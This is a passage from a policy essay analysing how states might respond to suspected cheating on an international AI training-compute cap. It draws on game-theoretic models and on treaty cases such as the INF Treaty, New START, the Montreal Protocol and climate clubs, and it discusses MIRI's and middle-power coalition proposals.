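The Krasnoyarsk case therefore supports consultation but not the belief that most violations are innocent, since Chayes and Chayes themselves note that this one was widely regarded as deliberate. Other complaints from the period fit their account better because most concerned ambiguous parts of the ABM Treaty. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes how the two governments settled these complaints with agreed statements on points such as what counted as a forbidden test.

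Staying silent might have been riskier than being patient. The Soviet Union had earlier put radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought that Washington's lack of reaction encouraged Moscow to go further at Krasnoyarsk.

The United States also had time to wait, because such radars take years to build, as it noted in its statement of 31 August 1988 (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1988). A radar cannot shoot down missiles, so the Soviet Union would have needed many other visible installations before it had a national defence. By contrast, a model trained above a compute cap could be useful to B on the day the training run ended.

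### A banned gas over the Yellow Sea

The CFC-11 episode involved a violation that a government may not have ordered. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required countries to end its production by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, so emissions should have declined slowly. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions had risen after 2012, which suggested that someone was making the gas again.

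The evidence at that stage did not show who was responsible. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then compared measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with computer models of how the wind carries pollution. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers estimated that eastern China emitted around 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than it had earlier. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. The increase in eastern China accounted for roughly half of the global rise, and the rest remained untraced.

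No party left the Montreal Protocol over the discovery. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* recounts that the Chinese government cracked down on illegal production. Global emissions fell from an average of 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to Science News. That returned them roughly to their 2008–2012 level.

The correction came quickly after scientists reported the problem, but some of the gas made in the meantime had probably not yet escaped. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, estimated that by 2019 eastern China held up to 112,000 tonnes more unreleased CFC-11 than before 2013, equal to 16 years of the extra emissions, probably because of the new production. They still thought the world had avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's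 recovery, "perhaps owing to timely reporting" and the action that followed in China.

Patience was easy here because foreign scientists could measure the gas without entering China, the Chinese government had little to gain from defending illicit foam chemicals, and the damage built up over years. A compute treaty might have none of these advantages if the suspected run belonged to B's army.

### When good compliance means little

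Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties and rarely punish one another, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They compare governments to school orchestras, which may rehearse less and still play few wrong notes because they have chosen easier music. Governments likewise tend to avoid treaties that they or their partners would want to break.

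Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart far from what they would have done without it. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs heavier penalties. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can answer cheating by raising tariffs again for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the payoffs and interest rate they chose, but the pattern follows whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

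Several admired treaties look shallow by this measure. The SALT II agreement let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, required much more, and states deliberately broke it. Unclear wording cannot explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

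The two schools explain the same success differently. For decades tanker crews ignored limits on the oil they could discharge at sea. In 1978 the UN's shipping agency began requiring new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to almost 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials can easily check a tank. Downs and colleagues add that port officials could hold a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are plausible, because easy inspections make a penalty much more likely to fall on the right ship.

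Their theory does not easily explain the treaties that ended the Cold War, which made deep cuts in missiles and conventional forces without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing, so its leaders no longer wanted what they gave up. By that reasoning, a deep AI treaty with weak penalties could work if governments came to fear the technology more than they want the lead. Otherwise, compliance depends largely on where they set the cap. Compliance would probably be excellent under a shallow limit, set far above any planned training run. But leading developers have already passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so a limit there would be deep, and the good record of easier treaties would be a poor guide to B's conduct.

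### Patience when months matter

This criticism weakens the argument for trusting B more than the argument for investigating it. Suppose that in 1,000 situations like B's, the state is cheating in 100, and that a strange power reading appears in 80 per cent of the cheating cases and 20 per cent of the honest ones. Then 80 of the readings come from cheats and 180 from honest states, so the chance that B is cheating, given such a reading, is 31 per cent. In the assurance game, A should still comply, since B is probably honest.

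Inspectors could then run a different kind of test with the same error rates. It must be different because a second meter would only register the same broken cooling system. If the result also points to cheating, 64 cheats and 36 honest states remain, so the chance that B is cheating rises to 64 per cent. If the result is clean, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The inspection can therefore change what A should do, whereas breaking the cap on the first reading would be a mistake more than two times in three. In the prisoner's dilemma, the inspection also helps to direct any penalty at a cheat rather than an honest state.

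The inquiry may take too long. If the strange reading arrives on the tenth day of the 29-day run described earlier, inspectors have 19 days to get in, and a consultation as slow as the one over Krasnoyarsk would end years too late. Waiting makes sense only if the inquiry can finish within the breakout time, or if A could still recover from a late finish. Spare data centres would let A wait longer, because it could catch up quickly. A can also give E more time than it can give B, since E would need about 87 days for the same run.

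Retaliation can do permanent harm too. If A trained a model in response to a false alarm, the model would still exist after the alarm was disproved, and would give B a real reason to break the cap. A could instead keep to the cap, demand entry by a fixed date and withhold something it can restore later, such as new chip sales. The United States did much the same over Krasnoyarsk when it stayed in the treaty but refused to sign another, though A would have to do it in weeks.

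## The case for suspending or leaving in response

A pause in chip sales may not worry B much if B expects a forbidden run to put it ahead for years. A could go further and threaten to stop observing the cap itself. Supporters argue that this threat holds the agreement together. No world government enforces treaties, so B gives up large training runs mainly because the others give them up too. If one forbidden run goes unanswered, B can expect to get away with another, and C, D and E may decide that their own restraint is pointless.

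The threat matters mainly if the states are playing the prisoner's dilemma. B then gains from every month it cheats while the others comply, and it will stop only if it expects to lose more than it gains.

### How delay weakens the threat

Suppose states A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every month, with no known last month. Each complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and from then on both cheat. Each state values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, is below 1. δ is lower if a government is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. If a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody will win the AI race for good, ending the game, its δ is at most 0.9.

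If B always complies, it gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. If B cheats and A discovers it after *k* months, B gets *T* for those months and *P* from then on. That is worth

[(1 − δᵏ)*T* + δᵏ*P*]/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if *R* ≥ *T* − δᵏ(*T* − *P*), which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs used so far (*T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1), the right-hand side is 2/4, or one half. The middle column of the table below gives the lowest δ that meets the condition.

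If A detects cheating quickly, it can deter B without punishing it permanently. Both states could instead cheat for a fixed time after the discovery and then go back to complying. B gains 2 for each month of undetected cheating and loses 2 for each month of punishment, but the losses come later, so they count for less. The last column gives the shortest punishment that deters a state with a δ of 0.9.

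| Months until A finds out | Lowest δ if punishment is permanent | Months of punishment needed if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 21 |
| 7 | 0.91 | No length is enough |

Slow verification therefore lengthens the suspension needed to deter cheating, and can make deterrence impossible. A two-month suspension deters a forbidden run that inspectors find within a month, but even a permanent one fails if they need seven months. Time A spends on consultation after the discovery has the same effect, because B keeps collecting 5 a month until A acts. If A waited out the 31 months that the Vienna Convention's procedure can take, only a state with a δ of at least about 0.98 would be deterred.

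The formula also assumes that B's advantage disappears once A responds, which may be wrong for AI. If B's early lead gave it 2 a month during the punishment instead of 1, the δ required for a four-month delay would rise from 0.84 to 0.90. If the lead gave B 3 a month, B would lose nothing by being punished, and no threat of this kind would work.

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in compliance checks, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model whether the lead gained by cheating on an AI agreement would justify the risk of a race. Two blocs comply until one detects cheating, and then both race without limits. Each bloc values continued compliance at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe at 0. If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating has a higher expected value than complying only when the first bloc to cheat has more than a 74 per cent chance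 of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep that chance close to 50 per cent.

The 74 per cent threshold looks too reassuring, because it rests on the assumption that losing to a rival is no better than a global catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that governments would probably disagree. If defeat were valued at 0.5, the threshold would fall to 61 per cent, and a modest head start might tempt B.

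### Punishing when nobody has cheated

So far A has known that B cheated. An economic theory of cartels covers the harder case in which A has only something like the power reading. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the other firms produce. When the price drops, a member may be secretly overproducing, or customers may be buying less.

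The firms in the model agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to producing as much as they would without a cartel, which pushes prices down further. After a fixed period they return to the agreed output, whatever the price did in the meantime.

If the trigger and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they let a low price pass, each firm could overproduce and blame weak demand. Once the war has begun, a firm that restricted its output on its own would only lose money. In earlier theories, the threat of punishment was enough to prevent cheating, so nobody ever had to carry it out. Green and Porter showed that this result depends on perfect information. When members can't observe one another clearly,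 occasional punishment may be part of a healthy agreement.

In one of their examples, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger each week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms cooperate for an average of 40 weeks between wars. Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s were close to these figures. With the treaty payoffs, a similar pattern would give each state an average of 2.6, less than the 3 from unbroken compliance but more than the 2.25 from tit-for-tat with errors. It does better than tit-for-tat because nobody retaliates against the punishment, which ends on a date everyone knows.

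Under this theory, A might have to respond to the power reading even if it thought B was probably honest, because if A excused every plausible story about cooling systems, B would have a reason to invent one. But the firms in the model have no inspectors who could find out why the price fell. Where inspectors can get into the site, A has a less damaging way to deal with a false story, so the theory applies much better after B has refused them access.

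### A missile that Russia said did not exist

In 2019 the United States carried out a threat to stop complying with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and left it. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, gave the American account in November 2018. He said Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. In this account, the two tests together let Russia develop a banned missile, although each test could look lawful by itself.

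The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied that such a missile existed. After American officials gave the missile's Russian designation in 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said it could fly no further than 480 kilometres. Russia also made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire forbidden cruise missiles.

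The first American responses left the treaty intact. In late 2017 Washington restricted trade with Russian companies involved in the programme and began researching its own ground-launched missile, which the treaty permitted as long as it didn't test the missile. Neither step changed Russia's position. In December 2018 the United States declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations in response. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

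Russia had already deployed the 9M729, according to the United States and its NATO allies. After the treaty ended, Russia offered a moratorium on stationing such missiles in regions where the United States had none. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles to the Philippines. That November Russia fired an intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025 and announced in December that Oreshnik missiles were in service in Belarus.

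Withdrawal freed the United States from a restraint that it believed Russia was ignoring, but did not bring Russia back into compliance. A defender of reciprocity can answer that the response came too late. If testing began in the late 2000s, as Coats said, Russia had about ten years before the United States stopped complying. With the invented payoffs, a state that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would gain from cheating even if the response took only seven years.

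The INF case is also a poor test of reciprocity because Washington had another reason to leave. China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the banned type, and American officials openly said that this was part of the problem. The United States also gave up little information by leaving, since the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. A would lose much more information if it left a compute agreement with working inspections.

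### A suspension that spared the limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended differently. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Over its life the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notices about their weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). They also inspected each other's bases until the pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. The inspections never resumed, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*.

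In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's caps. By late March Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

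The United States responded in June 2023 by withholding its own notices and revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. The State Department described these steps as reversible, and the United States also kept to the caps. *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty* (Madhani, 2023) reports that the White House was ready to discuss a future arms control framework without conditions. None of this restored the inspections. In its report on 2024, the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year but could not be sure.

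The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both sides keep the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that would include China. Moscow declared that neither side had any obligations left. On 11 February, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Höller (2026) points out in *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* that this reciprocity without a treaty has a weakness, because each side now has to judge the other's compliance from intelligence alone.

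American forces have moved closer to the old limits or prepared to exceed them. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the navy had begun loading extra missiles onto some submarines. The air force said that, if ordered, it could put several warheads on missiles that now carry one and restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52 bombers (Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52*). In March the air force tested a Minuteman III missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*.

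As late as July, however, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, had acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. In November the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

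New START is better evidence for partial suspension than the INF Treaty is for leaving. For almost three years, both governments suspended their duties to exchange information but said they were still observing the caps. However, losing that information creates doubt, which is dangerous in an assurance game because each side may build up its forces out of fear that the other is doing so. In NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warns that each country may now add hundreds of warheads for this reason.

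### When the punishment falls on everyone

The United States directed its missiles and withheld notices at Russia, the state it had accused. Under a compute cap among five states, a response is much harder to direct at one state. If A answers B's forbidden training run with one of its own, C, D and E lose the benefit of A's restraint although they have done nothing wrong. They would also gain little by joining the race, because each has only 10 per cent of the chips.

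The problem is worse if E is the one cheating. If A resumes restricted training to punish E, B then has a rival above the cap and a good reason to follow. A violation by a state with 10 per cent of the chips would have started a race between two states that together hold 70 per cent. E can see that A would be foolish to do this, so the threat is unlikely to deter E. The threat is more believable against B, because B's run could endanger A's position by itself.

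Green and Porter's firms face a similar limit, since they cannot cut prices for one suspected member alone. But they can all survive a price war, whereas a state that resumes training in an unsupervised AI race may itself be harmed by an accident. Aarne and Petrie add that an agreement relying only on verification leaves its members with large numbers of working chips. If it collapsed, they could use those chips for the banned training almost at once, and the race might be more dangerous than if they had never stopped.

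Whether A would carry out its threat therefore depends on what it fears. With the original payoffs, A is better off responding. If it fears an accident more than defeat, responding would hurt it, so B could cheat without expecting A to respond.

Fear of a race can still hold an agreement together. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a higher chance of catastrophe makes cheating less attractive. But if that fear is enough to restrain B, it is hard to assume that A, facing the same danger, will carry out its threat to race. The threat works best when B is unsure how much A fears a race, or when A's companies have training runs ready and its government would struggle to hold them back.

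Permanent punishment has a further weakness, even when A's first response is credible. After a few months of mutual cheating, both states would get 3 instead of 1 by going back to the cap. If B expects that A will be tempted to accept an offer to return, it will not believe a threat to abandon the cap for good. A suspension of two or three months is easier to believe, and the table shows that it is enough to deter B if A detects cheating quickly.

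A could also rely on the damage to B's reputation as punishment. Finke expects concern for reputation to be the main reason to comply with an AI limit if no state can halt another's training. But that concern restrains B only if B still needs the other states' trade and goodwill, and a state with a large lead in AI might not.

### Suspending something that can be restored

If lifting the cap is too dangerous and too broad, A can suspend something narrower, such as chip sales. A halt in sales affects mostly B and leaves the promises to C, D and E intact. A can also resume sales within a day if B turns out to be honest. The same payoffs roughly indicate whether a halt is enough.

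Mild penalties need faster verification than harsh ones. Suppose B loses 1 a month during a halt, half what it would lose from a return to mutual cheating, and B's monthly discount factor δ is 0.9. If A finds the forbidden run after one month and B then stops, a three-month halt cancels B's gain. If A needs four months to find it, B's gain is worth about 6.9, and B would lose only 6.6 even from a permanent halt.

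B may also refuse to stop. It then gets 5 a month from cheating and loses 1 because of the halt, which leaves it with 4, compared with 3 if it complied. A therefore needs either a penalty worth more than 2 a month, perhaps because C, D and E join in, or a believable threat to lift the cap if B persists. Partial suspension lets A postpone the dangerous step, but A may still need to be ready to take it. A treaty could set out the sequence in advance, so that B knows what comes next.

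A should respond by withholding goods or benefits, and should keep its own sites open to inspection. After New START lost its inspections and data exchanges, neither side could easily check the other's claims. If A turned away B's inspectors, B would become less certain that A was complying and would have better reason to cheat. A could also build spare data centres, as the United States researched a missile before leaving the INF Treaty, although the extra capacity would make any later race faster.

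B also needs a way to end the suspension. If inspectors have found one secret data centre, the other states will wonder how many they have missed, and a promise to close it will not reassure them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state which has cheated could accept more intrusive inspections for a time. A could restore chip sales in stages as those inspections come back clean. That would give B a reason to cooperate after being caught, which permanent punishment would not.

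Leaving is much harder to reverse and may also be slow. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal from a compute limit, because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. In four months, a 10,000-chip cluster could complete four of the 29-day runs described earlier. Notice can still serve as a last warning. In 2019, the United States gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty in six months unless Russia returned to compliance. If B ignores the warning and A leaves, A is free to train but loses its right to inspect B and its say in what C, D and E do next.

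## The case for going on with a smaller coalition

If B leaves, or the others prove that it cheated, A can also keep the cap in force with C, D and E. The four would still hold 70 per cent of the five states' chips and inspect one another, and B would have an agreement to return to. But B could then train whatever it liked while the others held back, and C might decide that it would rather be outside the agreement too.

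### Why members stay or leave

A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists devised this test for cartels, and *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) credits it to a 1983 paper by Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied it to environmental treaties in the early 1990s, as did Barrett (1994) in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. Barrett starts from the fact that no third party can enforce such a treaty, so each state must find membership worthwhile for itself.

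A simple example uses five states that, unlike A to E, are equal in size. A state that restrains itself gives up 5, and every state, including that one, gains 2. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*.

| States that restrain themselves | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
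| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Three is the smallest coalition whose members do better than they would with no coalition. When all five states join, each gets 5, but a state that leaves gets 8 because the other four still hold back. Leaving a coalition of four raises a state's payoff from 3 to 6. A member of a coalition of three has no reason to leave, because the remaining two would get −1 each by continuing, so they would give up as well and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider has no reason to join the three either, since its payoff would fall from 6 to 3.

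The stable coalition therefore has three members, who get 1 each, and two free riders, who get 6 each. The five states get 15 in total, compared with 25 under full restraint and 0 with no restraint. The three members are better off going on, even though the free riders do much better. This assumes that each state's restraint helps the others whatever the rest do, which is plausible for a cap against accidents but much less plausible for a cap meant to prevent a race.

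A coalition's willingness to go on without a member also makes leaving more attractive. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists use two competing concepts of stability. In the table, a state that leaves expects the others to continue. If it expected them to give up instead, it would get 0 rather than 8 by leaving the coalition of five, and all five would stay. But the others would get 3 each by continuing and nothing by giving up, so a threat to give up is hard to believe. A has the same problem with B, because B loses less by leaving the more clearly A promises to keep the cap whatever happens.

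Adding more states does not remove the incentive to leave. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) models identical countries that share a climate and finds that stable coalitions have only two or three members, however many countries there are. Ten countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Members of a bigger coalition must each cut emissions further, because the coalition takes into account the damage to more countries, so each member saves more by leaving. Barrett also found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. An AI agreement may be easier in this respect, because only a few states have enough chips for a very large training run.

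### What a penalty on outsiders changes

A state gains 3 by leaving the coalition of five, so a penalty of at least 3 on outsiders keeps all five in. Without a penalty, joining would leave a state 3 worse off, because it would give up 5 through restraint and get 2 back. If the penalty is slightly above 3, the two free riders will join the coalition of three.

In practice the penalty probably depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member can reduce each outsider's payoff by 0.9, for example by refusing to trade. Four members can then impose 3.6 on a state that leaves, which is enough to keep a coalition of five together. Three members can impose only 2.7, which is too little to attract a fourth. But if the two outsiders joined at the same time, each one's payoff would rise from 3.3 to 5. A coalition that waits until enough states are ready to join together may therefore succeed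 where recruiting them one at a time would fail.

These penalties give states a reason to stay in the agreement, but not to comply with it. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, call the term "self-enforcing" a bit misleading because it describes whether states stay in a treaty, not whether anyone makes them keep it. A penalty on outsiders can encourage secret cheating. A member of the coalition of five that cheats undetected gets 8, as an outsider would, but escapes the penalty. If inspectors catch half of such cheats, the penalty for cheating has to be at least 6 to deter it. B may have stayed in the agreement for so long because leaving openly would have left it worse off.

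### The trade bans in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol used such penalties. From 1990 its parties banned imports of the main ozone-destroying gases from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports to those states. They also stopped importing goods that contained the gases, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with the gases but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided this was not feasible. A state outside the treaty could be exempted from the bans if it showed that it kept to the treaty's limits.

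The treaty took effect only after eleven states with at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The first members therefore made up a large market, so staying out was costly from the start. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, so the parties had no non-members left to penalise.

It is hard to tell how much of this the bans achieved. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined in the next two years. Substitutes for the gases also became available, and Downs and colleagues stress that most of the early cuts came before ratification. Barrett later reviewed existing treaties in a book. According to Nordhaus's summary, he concluded that very few treaties on global problems induce states to invest much more than they would have done anyway, and that the ones that do include penalties in areas unrelated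 to the problem itself.

A halt in chip sales is what Nordhaus calls an external penalty, and so is a refusal to buy B's refrigerators. Both would leave the cap on training in place. An internal penalty uses only the moves of the original game, as when A answers B's training run with one of its own.

The ozone bans were also easy to apply because membership is public. Customs officers could check a list of parties without needing proof of what had happened inside a foreign factory. A ban on AI services from outside a coalition could also rely on a membership list. That would help because nobody can tell from using a chatbot how many operations its training took. But the ban would not apply to B while B remained a member under suspicion.

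Scott and Stephan raise a different objection to penalties in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*. They cite some evidence that coercion can crowd out people's own reasons for keeping their word, and they suggest that treaties may have the same problem. Although the evidence comes from contracts between individuals, not governments, it is still a reason to be careful with a partner like B, which may have kept to the cap willingly until the others began to threaten it.

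### A climate club in a model

Nordhaus tested how large an external penalty would need to be. In his model, 15 countries and regions decide whether to join a club whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He ran the model with four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. His test of stability was stricter than the one above because it required that no group of countries could gain by changing their membership together.

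His calculation for the United States assumes that the target price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and that all the other rich countries have joined. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club had a 4 per cent tariff, because the United States would escape the other members' tariffs and gain from its own.

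| Carbon price per ton | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Any price, with no tariff | Nobody joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Everyone joins at tariffs of about 2 per cent or more |
| $50 | The club gets over 90 per cent of the possible gains at tariffs of 5 per cent or more |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10 per cent |

The club fails at a target price of $100 because the tariff penalty does not rise with the target. A large country's own interest might justify a price of about a tenth of the target. Joining would mean going from $2.50 to $25 at the lower target and from $10 to $100 at the higher one, which costs far more, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. When a simulation started with the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and included no tariffs, the coalition fell apart every time.

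A compute cap that stops leading developers from training their next models is probably closer to the $100 case than to the $25 one. A government that expects the AI race to decide its place in the world will not drop out of the race to avoid a tariff of a few per cent. The regions that stayed out most often in the model were those where cuts would be expensive, such as South Africa and India. By the same reasoning, the states with the strongest AI industries would be the hardest to recruit.

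Two of Nordhaus's assumptions fit AI badly. He assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and wants trade law changed to forbid it, but the United States or China surely would. His penalty, a modest tariff, also benefits the countries that impose it, whereas a chip company that stops selling to an outsider loses revenue, so members would have more reason to leave enforcement to others. Nordhaus also leaves out damage that becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold, which is how many supporters of a compute cap see the danger.

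A club can set different requirements for different members. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier, whose members avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. First-tier members then have a reason to raise their own prices, because second-tier members must match part of any increase. The stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions, four and a half times as much as countries would achieve without coordination. A compute agreement could do the same by giving C, D and E lighter reporting duties than A, though giving them a looser cap would defeat the agreement's purpose.

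### MIRI's plan for states that stay out

Tariffs make it expensive to stay outside, but an outsider can pay them and train its model anyway. MIRI's researchers want to deny outsiders the means to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. A common objection is that states outside the agreement could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, while the members wait.

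MIRI replies that an outsider needs chips, and that a few companies control the steps in making them. These include Nvidia and TSMC; the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that etch the finest circuits; and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which dominate the market for the chips' special memory. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and its close allies all belonged to the coalition, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

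Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also gather their own chips in registered data centres, where inspectors would check how people use them, to keep outsiders from renting them. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

Knowledge is harder to confine, so the draft would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved outside the coalition to continue such work would risk arrest. Members would interview researchers, place auditors in selected organisations, protect whistleblowers and offer former AI developers paid work on safer research.

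Outsiders would also have reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's computing power for harmless purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, and those with many advanced chips could also expect sanctions and visa bans. If any state, member or not, moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft also recognises a right to narrow military operations if other methods fail. The law of countermeasures would not permit such operations, since it excludes force.

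Before leaving, a state would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its registered chips and other assets useful for superintelligence. If it then raced ahead, it would still face the same escalation. These terms address the worry that B might join, build up its computing power with the members' help and then leave. But B would have to help disarm itself after deciding to leave, and a state that leaves in order to race has strong reason to refuse.

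Refusing to sell chips also works slowly. Suppose E leaves, its chips last five years each, and it bought them at an even pace. Without new ones, it loses a fifth of its stock in the first year. A training run that took 87 days when E left would take about 109 by the end of that year. Over five years this could end E's programme, but it would hardly hinder a run that E began next month.

MIRI concedes several other weaknesses. Outsiders are expensive to watch, especially while the coalition is small, and members could secretly move research to them. A few experts who emigrated could greatly help a foreign project. Better algorithms would let outsiders do more with fewer chips, though MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage that way. Companies inside the coalition would complain about unregulated competitors and might lobby their governments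 not to join.

MIRI's historical examples are less reassuring than intended. It cites North Korea and Iran to show how other states can respond to a country that seeks dangerous technology. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Repeated sabotage delayed Iran's programme, which supports the weaker claim that a determined coalition can slow such a country down.

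The plan depends mainly on who is in the coalition. MIRI expects the United States and China to be founding members, and MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares them to wartime allies such as Britain and the Soviet Union, which set aside their hostility when Germany became the greater danger. It grants that the threat from AI may not look as clear as an invasion. A and B could together cut off E's chip supply if E left, but the remaining members would have much less to withhold from B if B left and could make its own chips, as China is trying to do.

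### Starting without the superpowers

A proposal from late 2025 instead has other states begin first, without either superpower. The commentator Anton Leicht attributes it to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. It is aimed at middle powers, states such as Japan, Canada or Germany that have large economies but cannot compete for the lead in AI. According to the proposal, these states must currently ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, a hope that fails if the winner loses control of its AI.

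The members would themselves accept inspections and limits on AI research, possibly using MIRI's articles for the technical part. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. The agreement would list forbidden steps in AI research and attach a penalty to each. As a state outside the agreement took more dangerous steps, the members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. That would stretch existing law a long way, since the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defence for a state that suffers an armed attack.

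All members would impose each penalty together. Outsiders would then know in advance the penalty for a given step, and any retaliation would be spread across the whole group.

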